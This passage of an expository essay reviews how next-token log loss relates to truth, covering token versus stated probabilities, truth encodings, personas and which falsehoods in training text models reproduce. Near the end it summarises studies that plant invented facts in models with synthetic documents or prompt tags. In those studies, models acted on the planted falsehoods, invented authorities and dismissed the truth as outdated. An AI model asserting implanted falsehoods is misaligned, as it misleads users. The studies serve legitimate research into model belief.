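| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | How writers who saw the toss continue the text | 69% |
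| Answers | What someone says who wants to be right as often as possible | 100% |
| Events | How the coin lands | 60% |

They argue that pretraining teaches a model to complete text, while training it to answer questions shifts it towards giving answers. They conclude that researchers who find an instruction-tuned model's token probabilities overconfident have made a "category error", because those probabilities should concentrate on the model's best answer. Suppose one model answers a question about a man's birth date with "March 22, 1958" and another with "I think he was born on March 22, 1958, but not sure". Both may give that date every time if neither has a better candidate, so the second model's lower confidence shows only in its wording.

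This argument assumes that accuracy is the only goal. Supervised fine-tuning still rewards matching the answers in its data, and in RLHF the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages putting all the probability on one answer. Accuracy also can't explain every case where a model repeats one answer. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg told assistants to "flip a fair coin" and sampled their replies in the ordinary way, Llama 3 and Gemma always answered heads, and GPT-4 did so 89% of the time. Neither side of a fair coin is a better guess, and the instruction called for a random result.

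Wagner and Abend apply the distinction to *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), which compares two ways of testing what a model knows about language. The first is to read the model's probability for the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". The second is to quote those words and ask the model which word is most likely to follow. Hu and Levy expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities both times. Wagner and Abend reply that the question calls for the single most likely word, so "are" should get a probability near 1 even if most writers, but not all, use it. That explains why the probabilities differ. It doesn't explain why Hu and Levy also found that the answers to questions were worse judgments about language than the probabilities read directly, because putting more probability on the right word would not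 make an answer worse.

### Stated probabilities

Wagner and Abend's remedy is to have the model write out a probability, which they call second-order prediction. Someone who wants to be accurate has to say "heads" when asked to guess the toss, but can say "60%" when asked for the chance of heads. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they call this "the only theoretically sound method" of getting event probabilities from a language model. In the version dated May 2026, they use the milder "a theoretically sound method" and make an exception for a separately trained probability estimator.

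An experiment by Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, supports part of their case. They told Llama 3.1 70B the probability of getting a 1 rather than a 0 and asked it for a sample, repeating this 100 times for each of 101 probabilities. The share of 1s differed from the probability in the prompt by an average of 25 percentage points, or 12 when the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes. Yet when shown 100 samples from an ordinary random number generator, the model was good at rejecting probabilities that did not fit them. So how often a model gives an answer can be a poor guide to a probability, even one stated in its prompt.

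A stated probability is also text, however, and a base model learns to predict it as it predicts any other text. The channel now runs from the writer's belief $b$ to a number on the page:

$$P(\text{“50%”})=\sum_b P(b)\,P(\text{“50%”}\mid b).$$

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. Of the writers who state its chance of landing heads, 70% write "50%" because they assume that coins are fair, and 30% have tested it and write "60%". Log loss is lowest when the model gives "50%" a probability of 0.70. If the model must then give one answer and is judged by whether it agrees with the next writer, it will always say "50%". When writers state a probability, they don't have to guess heads or tails at random for the model to learn the coin's true chance, but their beliefs must still be correct, and they may round or exaggerate the numbers they publish.

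Wagner and Abend accept that second-order prediction needs an unbiased belief and that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. They regard biased beliefs and poor calibration as limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning, which post-training can improve. Removing a preference for heads from token probabilities, they argue, would require different data or a different loss. But post-training also improves stated probabilities by using different data or a different loss. If it rewards a model for agreeing with what people say about the coin, the model will learn to repeat "50%". [Scoring the number against actual tosses](#) pushes the model towards 60% instead, and a developer could score the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails" against the same tosses.

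The word "only" is therefore too strong. By Wagner and Abend's own analysis, token probabilities are sound when every writer saw the outcome and reported it faithfully, as on the website that publishes every toss. They rightly add that such text is uncommon. A stated probability has the practical advantage of letting a model give its best answer and its uncertainty in the same reply.

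## How predicting writers rewards knowledge of the world

The probability of a sentence seldom equals the probability of the event it describes. Log loss can still reward a model for knowing about the event, because what happened partly determines what people write. The size of the reward depends on how closely their words follow the facts.

### Averaging over worlds and writers

A model that predicts the next word of an unfinished text faces two kinds of uncertainty. The text may leave the relevant facts open, and it seldom settles who is writing. Let $w$ stand for a possible state of the world and $a$ for a possible writer, with her beliefs, purpose and style. The best prediction of the next token $x$ after the context $c$ is

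$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_{w,a}P(w,a\mid c)\,P(x\mid w,a,c).$$

Each term is the probability that a particular writer in a particular world would continue with $x$, multiplied by the probability of that writer and world given the text so far. This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any optimal predictor, whether or not the model computes the sum internally.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this kind to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-3 receives the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and ranks "Polish" first. The first two lines make it likely that the writer is listing nationalities rather than, say, occupations. The word itself then comes from knowledge about Curie. Xie and colleagues prove that, for a simplified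 kind of text, the weight moves to the right hidden pattern as examples accumulate, if the possible patterns differ enough.

The invented shares for "The capital of Australia is" can illustrate the part of the sum that concerns writers. Let 75% of writers know their capitals and always write "Canberra", while the other 25% guess, choosing Canberra 20% of the time, Sydney 60% and Melbourne 20%. Together they produce the familiar 80%, 15% and 5%. Now let the same writer have named Canada's capital earlier in the text. Writers who know their capitals put Ottawa, which is correct, 96% of the time and slip into "Toronto" 4% of the time. The guessers put Ottawa 40% of the time and Toronto 60%. Bayes' rule then gives these predictions, rounded to whole percentages:

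| Capital of Canada given earlier | Chance that the writer knows her capitals | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Ottawa | 88% | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| Toronto | 17% | 33% | 50% | 17% |

Suppose a writer has named Toronto as Canada's capital and is about to name Australia's. A model predicting the next word would have to rank Sydney first, even if it assigned probability 1 to Canberra being the capital, because the earlier mistake is evidence about what this writer believes.

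### What a fact is worth

The loss also gives a price for each piece of knowledge. Let $F$ be a fact that the context leaves open, such as who won a match, and $X$ the next token. The lowest expected loss without the fact is the entropy of the next token given the context, $H(X\mid C)$. With the fact it is $H(X\mid F,C)$. The saving is therefore

$$H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid F,C)=I(F;X\mid C),$$

which information theorists call the conditional mutual information between the fact and the next token. It is zero exactly when the fact makes no difference to the next token's probabilities, given the context.

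Any scoring rule puts some value on extra information, but log loss does so unusually consistently. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) require that merging outcomes never make a piece of information more valuable if the merger discards nothing relevant to it. For example, if knowing a result doesn't help predict whether a writer will choose "won" or "triumphed", treating the two words as one shouldn't raise the value of knowing the result. They prove that with three or more outcomes, only mutual information, which is the expected reduction in log loss, meets this requirement, apart from a change of units.

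Knowing who won a match can make a model's loss on a match report much lower. If the context leaves two teams equally likely to have won and journalists name the right winner 99% of the time, a model that doesn't know the result has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on the winner's name. A model that knows the result, perhaps from other reports of the same match in its training data, has an expected loss of 0.056 nats, which is 0.637 nats lower.

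Knowing whether a claim is true reduces log loss far less when most writers repeat the claim either way. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. If it is true, every writer repeats it, and if it is false, 95% still repeat it and 5% deny it. Knowing whether it is true then saves only 0.018 nats, all of it from predicting the sceptics. If nobody denies a myth, knowing that it is false saves nothing.

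How much knowing a fact lowers the loss also depends on what the text has already revealed. Once the winner's name has appeared in a headline, knowing the result barely helps predict that name in the next paragraph. Over a whole document, knowing a yes-or-no fact can lower the total loss by at most ln 2 nats on average, however many sentences depend on it, because the mutual information between the fact and the text cannot exceed the uncertainty about the fact. The same knowledge can lower the loss again in every new document that leaves the fact uncertain.

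### From the fact to the page

Facts don't write themselves down. A result reaches the page because a reporter saw it or an official recorded it, and a medical claim reaches the page because someone believes it. If $B$ stands for these beliefs and records, the route is a chain, $F\to B\to X$, in which the fact affects the text only through $B$. The chain rule for mutual information lets one expand $I(F,B;X)$ in two ways. With the context left out to keep the symbols short,

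$$I(B;X)+I(F;X\mid B)=I(F;X)+I(B;X\mid F).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because once the beliefs and records are given, the fact has no further influence on the text. Rearranging gives

$$I(F;X)=I(B;X)-I(B;X\mid F)\;\le\;I(B;X).$$

The data processing inequality implies that text cannot contain more information about a fact than about the beliefs and records through which the fact reached the page. The difference is the information the text contains about writers' beliefs beyond what the fact explains, which includes their mistakes.

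Information about what a writer believes can reduce log loss much more than information about the truth. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely to be right, and writers believe the right answer 80% of the time and write what they believe. Being given the writer's belief reduces a model's average loss on the answer by 0.693 nats, while being given the truth reduces it by only 0.193. A model given the truth can still reduce its loss by 0.500 nats if it is also given the belief, but the truth adds nothing once a model has the belief.

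By the same chain, text can't contain more information about the fact than the beliefs and records do, so $I(F;X)\le I(F;B)$. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) describes an experiment as a process that turns an unknown value into a random result, and a corrupted experiment as one with noise added to the result. Someone who has the original result could add the noise herself, so the corrupted version can't lead to better decisions under any loss function.

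In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) use this inequality to argue against language models. They consider an analyst who summarises a numerical record, such as an insurer's claims, in words. If the words leave $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about a quantity with $m$ possible values, any model that sees only the words, whatever its size, must get the quantity wrong with probability at least $(\eta-1)/\log_2(m-1)$. With 1,025 possible values and six bits of remaining uncertainty, the model is wrong at least half the time.

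The bound is correct, but it applies only where text gives a writer's description instead of the record itself. Much text is itself a record, such as a league table, census table or laboratory result, and a model can learn from many such records at once. The inequality also limits a whole collection of text only to what all the beliefs and records behind it contain together, which can include a pattern that no individual writer noticed. Many writers can also reveal a fact that each of them knew only imperfectly if their errors are independent, but if they all copied one mistaken source, they reveal no more about the fact than that source does.

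Text may also leave the writer's meaning unclear. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty about what a speaker means by an utterance into a part that context would resolve and a part that would remain even with the context. On a building site, "Slab!" means "bring me the slab", which the word alone doesn't convey. They prove that the total uncertainty limits how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance, however much text the system has learned from. But their "context" includes the earlier conversation, which a language model often receives. For a full transcript, the limit therefore comes from what the participants could see or knew but didn't write.

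*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same chain. It treats language as the model's only link to people's shared understanding of the world, and argues that a model that predicts language well must mirror that understanding in its internal structure. The data processing inequality doesn't support so strong a claim, because it sets only an upper limit on what a model can learn. To predict well, a model needs to track only the distinctions that change what people write.

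### Learning a hidden variable from tokens

These reductions in loss are possible in principle, but a model has to learn to make them. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested whether a model would learn to track a hidden variable when doing so lowers its loss very little per token. A larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. The direction slightly changed the choice of words but never appeared in the text. Jerpelea estimates that each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the direction.

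Jerpelea then trained a much smaller model from scratch on the documents, using only next-token prediction. A linear formula applied to the small model's internal activity identified the current direction at 58% of positions, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the larger model's probabilities. The small model had therefore learned much of what could be inferred from the text about its hidden cause. However, a planted direction is easier to learn than most facts because it affects every token in the collection.

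### True statements that occur together

A writer's reliability is a hidden variable of the same kind. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) try to explain why a linear formula applied to a trained model's internal activity can often separate true statements from false ones. They propose that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. For example, someone who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than other writers to add that the Earth is flat. If they are right, a model can lower its loss by tracking whether the earlier statements in a text were true.

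As evidence that such clusters exist, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event had happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, of which 2.1% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair would be certain-false 0.044% of the time. For pairs from the same article, the figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

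This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because "certain-false" describes events that the article presents as not having happened. A report on a cancelled summit may state that the leaders did not meet, did not talk and did not sign anything, and all three statements would be true. The count therefore shows that non-events cluster by article, but not that false assertions do.

The main experiment uses an artificial language in which the clustering holds by design. Each training sequence has four tokens that form two subject-attribute pairs, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute. A hidden yes-or-no variable, the truth bit, controls both attributes in a sequence. With probability $\rho$ it is yes, and both attributes are correct. Otherwise a program draws both at random from the whole list of attributes. A model that infers the truth bit from the first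 pair can therefore predict the second attribute better.

If 80% of sequences are truthful and there are four possible attributes, a random draw is still right one time in four. The second attribute is therefore correct with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85, and each of the three wrong attributes has probability 0.05. A model that ignores the truth bit has an expected loss of

$$-0.85\ln 0.85-3\times 0.05\ln 0.05=0.588\text{ nats}.$$

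A model given the truth bit has zero loss on truthful sequences and a loss of ln 4 on the others, for an average of 0.20 × ln 4 = 0.277 nats. This is 0.31 nats lower than the loss of a model without the bit. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches the entropy of the truth bit, $-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$, which is 0.50 nats when 80% of sequences are truthful. This entropy is largest when half the sequences are truthful.

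No model receives the bit directly, so 0.31 nats is the most it can save. A wrong first attribute proves that the sequence is random, but a correct one raises the probability of a truthful sequence only from 80% to 94%, since a random sequence can also be correct by chance. Using the first pair saves 0.18 nats. With many possible attributes, chance matches are rare, and the first pair reveals the bit almost perfectly.

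Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, mostly on data with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% truthful sequences. The networks learned in two phases. In the first, within 1,000 batches of training data, they memorised each subject's correct attribute and predicted it with near certainty, even in random sequences. In the second, after about 7,500 batches, a linear formula could suddenly separate truthful from random sequences. At roughly the same time, the networks began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a wrong first pair. At these settings, knowing the truth bit reduces the loss on the last token by only about 0.056 nats, which may help explain the delay. The second phase came later when 99.9% of sequences were truthful, and never came when all of them were, since knowing the bit then doesn't reduce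 the loss.

Ravfogel and colleagues traced how this works in the simplest version of the network. The network retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the first subject and subtracts the attribute it reads. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector of internal activity. A later step rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what is left after the cancellation and makes the prediction of the second attribute more confident.

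In this language, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows a subject. If most sequences paired Australia with Sydney, the network would memorise Sydney and treat "Australia, Canberra" as a sign of an unreliable sequence. The experiment shows that log loss can reward a model for tracking whether a text agrees with most of its training text, which amounts to tracking truth only where most writers are right.

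Tests on existing models gave partly similar results. When completing factual sentences, Llama 3 8B gave the correct word a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its internal activity from false toward true statements, by the average difference between them, raised the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published intermediate versions, factual recall rose from 24% to 77% between training steps 3,000 and 60,000. Over the same steps, a linear classifier became better at telling whether the preceding statements were true, so the two phases overlapped. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that the rescaling step produced the separation in this model. These results do not settle whether such a signal amounts to a belief.

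### Personas

A model may also recognise reliable writers by how they write. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can infer the likely beliefs and goals of a text's author and use them to predict what comes next. To illustrate this, he trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an artificial encyclopedia. A third of the articles came from authors who held one set of beliefs, a third from authors who held another, and a third from authors who accepted both sets, contradictions included. The articles didn't identify their authors, but a linear formula could recover the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's activity at the fifth statement. The network's generated articles contradicted one another, but 31% were consistent with the first type of author and 33% with the second. Andreas concludes that such a network has no beliefs as a whole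 and only represents those of the author it is currently predicting.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, add that writers come in groups. Medical agencies and quality newspapers share a formal style and many opinions, so a model can treat them as variants of one truthful "persona". If such a writer is right about vaccines, the model can predict that she will also be right about the climate, even if no text connects the two subjects. This grouping matters because no single writer is right about everything, so a model needs a way to connect writers who are right about different things.

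To test whether the grouping is necessary, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic written by imaginary agents. Each equation began with a symbol for its author and used an invented operator with two possible meanings. For example, an operator might mean addition or subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 gave 5 or 1. For each operator, the researchers chose one meaning at random to count as true. Three agents used all four operators in the training data, and four others used only three. The experiment tested which meaning the networks would predict when those four agents used the operator missing from their training equations.

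In one version, two of the three fully observed agents were truthful on every operator and the third on none. The network predicted that an agent who had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on the fourth, and that an untruthful one would remain untruthful. In the other version, each fully observed agent was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between them. The network then showed no clear pattern in its predictions, and it predicted that the most truthful of the four agents would give the false answer on the new operator, because the most similar fully observed agent did so.

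The networks had also computed both the true and the false answer. Linear classifiers applied to the networks' activity just before they answered recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent, and the false one in 79% to 96%. The classifiers recovered the answer to an unrelated operation, used as a control, in at most 48% of cases. The networks therefore retained the true answer even when they were about to predict a false one.

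The experiment chose at random which meaning counted as true, so it shows that a network can learn which agents agree with one another. Nothing in the experiment would lead the network to favour the agents who are right. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features define a truthful persona in real text, or whether those features are only superficially correlated with truth. A formal style, for example, is easy for untruthful writers to copy.

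Their evidence from a real model is mixed too. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an assistant based on Meta's LLaMA, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Human judges then rated 58% of its answers to unrelated questions from the same collection as truthful, up from 32%. But Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in that collection. On a different set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering that share to 31%.

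### Predicting errors and correcting them

A well-known argument in AI safety holds that predicting people can demand more ability than imitating them. An imitator only has to produce something a person might have written, while log loss depends on the probability a predictor assigns to what the person did write. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633 = 89 × 97". An imitator can work in the same order, but a predictor is given 8633 first and has to factor it. With larger primes, factoring becomes far harder than multiplying. Similarly, scientists learn the results they report by running an experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate them. Log loss can therefore reward abilities beyond those of the writers.

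This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because the number 8633 already determines its factors. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that computation can't add information that its inputs lack, but can make more of the information they contain accessible. The argument also doesn't establish how far training will go. A model with limited capacity gains little from predicting rare details, such as lists of factors or the random slips of individual writers.

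Predicting a writer's error can also take more knowledge than making it. A pupil who forgets to carry the ten writes 47 + 38 = 75. To predict her answer, a model has to add the digits as she does and recognise from her earlier answers that she doesn't carry. If only some pupils make this mistake, the model must also work out the correct sum, 85, and give each answer the right probability.

But log loss rewards the model for predicting the pupil's error and penalizes it for correcting the error. Her earlier answers suggest that she will write 75, although the correct sum is 85. If she does, a model that gave 85 a probability of 99% and 75 a probability of 1% incurs a loss of 4.6 nats.

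## Which falsehoods in the training text a model reproduces

A model that sees an addition problem can predict the wrong answer of a pupil who never carries the ten, but not that of a pupil who slips at random, even if both pupils are wrong equally often. Suppose half of all writers solve a problem correctly and the other half are split evenly among twelve mistakes. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each mistake about 4%, so its most likely answer is correct. If the other half all make the same mistake, the correct answer and the mistake each get 50%.

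Scattered errors therefore don't become a model's most probable answer, even if the model only matches what people write. (Models also make errors that appear in no text, but those have other causes.) Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether trained networks give correct answers a higher probability than their share of the text.

### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

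Krestnikov wrote a program that produces mathematical problems with step-by-step solutions, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each training collection contained 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the program chose each error at random from the possible errors for that problem, which averaged 12. In the other, it used the same false rule to produce the wrong solutions for every problem of a given type.

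To see how a network divided its probability, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution the program could have written. If the network gives the correct solution a probability of $c$ and the $n$ wrong ones probabilities of $f_1$ to $f_n$, the correct solution's share is

$$\frac{c}{c+f_1+f_2+\dots+f_n}.$$

A network that had memorised the collection would give 50% probability to the correct solution and 50% to the error paired with that problem. A network that had learned only that half the solutions were wrong would also give the correct solution 50%, but would spread the rest over all the possible errors. Giving the correct solution 50% minimises log loss on this collection, so any higher share must come from how a limited network learns rather than from the scoring rule.

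Researchers more often compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can be misleading. If a network gave the correct answer a probability of 50% and spread the other 50% evenly over 12 wrong answers, the correct answer would have 92% of the probability in any such comparison, even though the network was just as likely to produce a wrong answer as the correct one.

The table gives the correct solution's average share for four network sizes. The last column covers only problems whose two solutions have the same length.

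| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest network gave correct solutions a probability 9 points higher than their share of the text. A second collection, from a different program, gave nearly the same result, 59.4%. Comparing the correct solution only with the error in the training data would have given 77.6%. The two averages imply that the network put roughly 59% on the correct solution, 17% on the error that appeared with that problem in training, and 24% on errors that never did. The network had evidently not memorised which error went with which problem, but this doesn't explain why all the errors together got less than 50%.

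Small networks scatter probability over solutions that never occurred, so the smaller networks' low shares for the correct solution don't mean that they rated errors as more likely. When Krestnikov trained networks on related arithmetic problems with no errors, the smallest gave the correct solution a share of 64.1%, while the largest gave it 99.7%.

Correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed one false rule, at any size. They scored slightly below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. A similar test altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Networks trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference.

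Changing the proportions affected random errors differently from errors that followed one false rule. With four random errors for every correct solution, matching the text would give the correct solution 20%, but the 86-million-parameter network gave it 36.1%. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the false solution won 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it won 90%.

The difference also appeared in the networks' written answers. When the networks always chose the likeliest next token, the largest one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for the largest one trained with errors that followed a consistent rule. Some of this gap would arise even if both networks matched their training text perfectly, because random errors split the incorrect 50% among different wrong answers.

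### Simple errors and predictable errors

Krestnikov's first explanation was that training favours whatever compresses the text best. One correct method covers every problem, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A consistent false rule is as compact as the correct method, so training should not favour the correct method over it. If this explanation is right, networks should give less probability to false rules that take more information to describe.

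The current version of the paper withdraws that explanation, although the title still refers to it. The original evidence came from training networks on several competing false rules. The correct solution won 47% of comparisons when there was one false rule and 79% when there were two. But its share of the probability against all the wrong solutions together hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule split the wrong solutions' probability without reducing the total.

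A further experiment varied the complexity of a single false rule. The rule multiplied two numbers correctly, then added an amount from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. Larger tables take more information to store, so under the compression account, the correct solution's advantage should grow with table size. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against all the errors the table could produce was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

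The first of those figures is an exception to the main pattern. With a one-entry table, the rule adds the same amount every time, so it is simple and perfectly consistent. Yet the correct solution still had an advantage at every size, reaching 62.6% in the smallest network. Length can't explain this. The rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps correct, which may have given the networks extra practice at true arithmetic. No experiment has tested this possibility, and Krestnikov doesn't explain the advantage.

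The most informative experiment varied how easily a network could predict which error would appear. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share against the same set of about 17 possible errors each time, but changed how the program chose among them. For a network with 474 million parameters, the shares on new problems were:

| How the program chose the error | Share of the correct solution |
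|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the sum of all the numbers in the problem, a rule the networks never learned | 54.8% |
| From the sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| From the sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| From one last digit, a rule the networks could learn | 43.4% |

Correct solutions lost their advantage only when the networks could predict the error. Errors that followed a fixed rule didn't remove the advantage if the networks couldn't predict them. The difference between the results for random errors and for the one-digit rule persisted in networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

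The correct solution still had 65% of the probability in a direct comparison with the error that the one-digit rule selects, so it doesn't follow that the networks came to prefer that error. Its overall share fell below 50% because much of the remaining probability went to errors the rule would not have selected. Krestnikov can't tell whether the networks had shifted towards the false answers or had become less sure of the arithmetic. The collections also contained different problems, so the networks may have differed in skill.

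These results come from artificial mathematics and networks far smaller than current commercial models. An older network design with 413 million parameters showed only a marginal preference against random errors (51.2%), so that preference may depend partly on the architecture. The lack of a preference against consistent rules was more stable across the experiments, apart from the one exception.

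### Common misconceptions

Many people hold the same false beliefs, so misconceptions are more like Krestnikov's consistent rules than like random slips. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) noted in *Truthful AI* that GPT-3 would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, even when the prompt asked for accurate answers.

In the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, although larger models did better on most other tests at the time. Lin and colleagues saw this as the expected result of learning from web text, since a model that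 predicts the text better also predicts its misconceptions better.

Two features of the test may have exaggerated the effect. An answer counted as truthful if it said nothing false, so small models gained from vague or irrelevant replies. While writing the questions, the researchers also discarded many that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly. This filtering can't fully explain the effect, because larger models also did worse in a separate model family that played no part in choosing the questions.

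TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and that most of the improvement came after RLHF. The questions and answers have been public for about five years, so a current model's high score may partly reflect training on them. The early result doesn't show that larger models are worse at facts in general. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that larger models did better on the colours of bananas and other objects.

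### What is true and what sounds true

Misconceptions spread partly because they sound true. Plausible claims usually are true, so a model could predict a lot of text well by recognising plausibility alone. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, devised prompts to distinguish recognising truth from recognising plausibility. Each prompt begins with correctly labelled claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. These labels fit both a rule based on whether claims are true and a rule based on whether they sound true.

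The last claim in the prompt has no label, and the two rules disagree about it. It is either a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or a misconception, such as that frogs are reptiles. Another misconception Wen and colleagues give is that the North Star is the brightest star in the night sky. The test contains 287 surprising truths and 277 misconceptions. The model's answer is whichever of "True" and "False" it gives the higher probability.

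Wen and colleagues ran the test on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from two openly published families, OLMo3 and Apertus. The models repeatedly switched between answering by truth and answering by plausibility, even late in training, so accuracy didn't rise steadily. Such switches can be abrupt. In a related test, the prompt gives subtraction and addition problems whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a problem whose answer breaks the sequence. The largest OLMo3 model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

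Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable over the same training, so the models hadn't become worse in general. One further training step changed almost nothing, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings on the number test without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and general methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. When they continued training a checkpoint on data chosen to favour one method, its behaviour on the number test settled into that method. They didn't repeat this with the test of truth.

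The training loss also looked stable while the answers switched. Truth and plausibility coincide for most claims in ordinary text, so average log loss depends very little on which one a model tracks. But the test measures what a model infers from a particular prompt, so a checkpoint that labels "Frogs are reptiles" as true might still call frogs amphibians when completing an ordinary sentence.

### Invented facts

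Researchers can also add a falsehood to a model's training text and see what the model then asserts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 invented facts in *Believe It or Not*. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all consistent with a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, using next-token prediction.

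One invented fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested for such facts indirectly, by asking the fine-tuned models for smart-oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally used the invented facts. They mostly kept doing so even when the researchers told them that their recent training included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. A different model with the same training about cakes mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, then chose 450°F.

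Plausible invented facts lasted better than absurd ones. Models trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The probability that the original model gave the false answer in multiple-choice questions predicted much of the variation in how well an invented fact took hold. In a smaller model, linear classifiers could use internal activity to tell most invented facts from true ones, but failed on the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events.

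Training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, was usually enough for a model to start repeating a falsehood. That is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but the documents were concentrated in the last stage of training and all agreed with one another. Making them more consistent and direct strengthened the effect considerably, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

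The apparent authority of the sources also made no clear difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models adopted the falsehoods about equally. This is compatible with the idea that models track which writers are reliable, because a model can learn to discount a source only if that source's text sometimes disagrees with other text in a recognisable way. Here every source gave the same false account, so log loss rewarded predicting that account whoever the author was.

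Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, made falsehoods predictable in a more general way. They fine-tuned a model on documents about thousands of invented facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They included some true facts too, so that the presence of a tag wouldn't signal that the fact was false. Then they put a new invented fact in the tag and asked the model about it.

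The original model, Qwen3-8B, acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In some answers, the model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated. It had learned from the training that the text after the tag agrees with whatever the tag states, much as Krestnikov's networks could learn which digit determined the error. But the effect was shallower than that of training on a single falsehood, and the model gave up its answer more readily when a user challenged it.

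### Text from before a given date

A model trained only on old text receives the period's mistakes without later corrections, and it lacks whatever knowledge its sources lack. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, points out that such a model has no later knowledge to suppress, unlike a modern model imitating the period.

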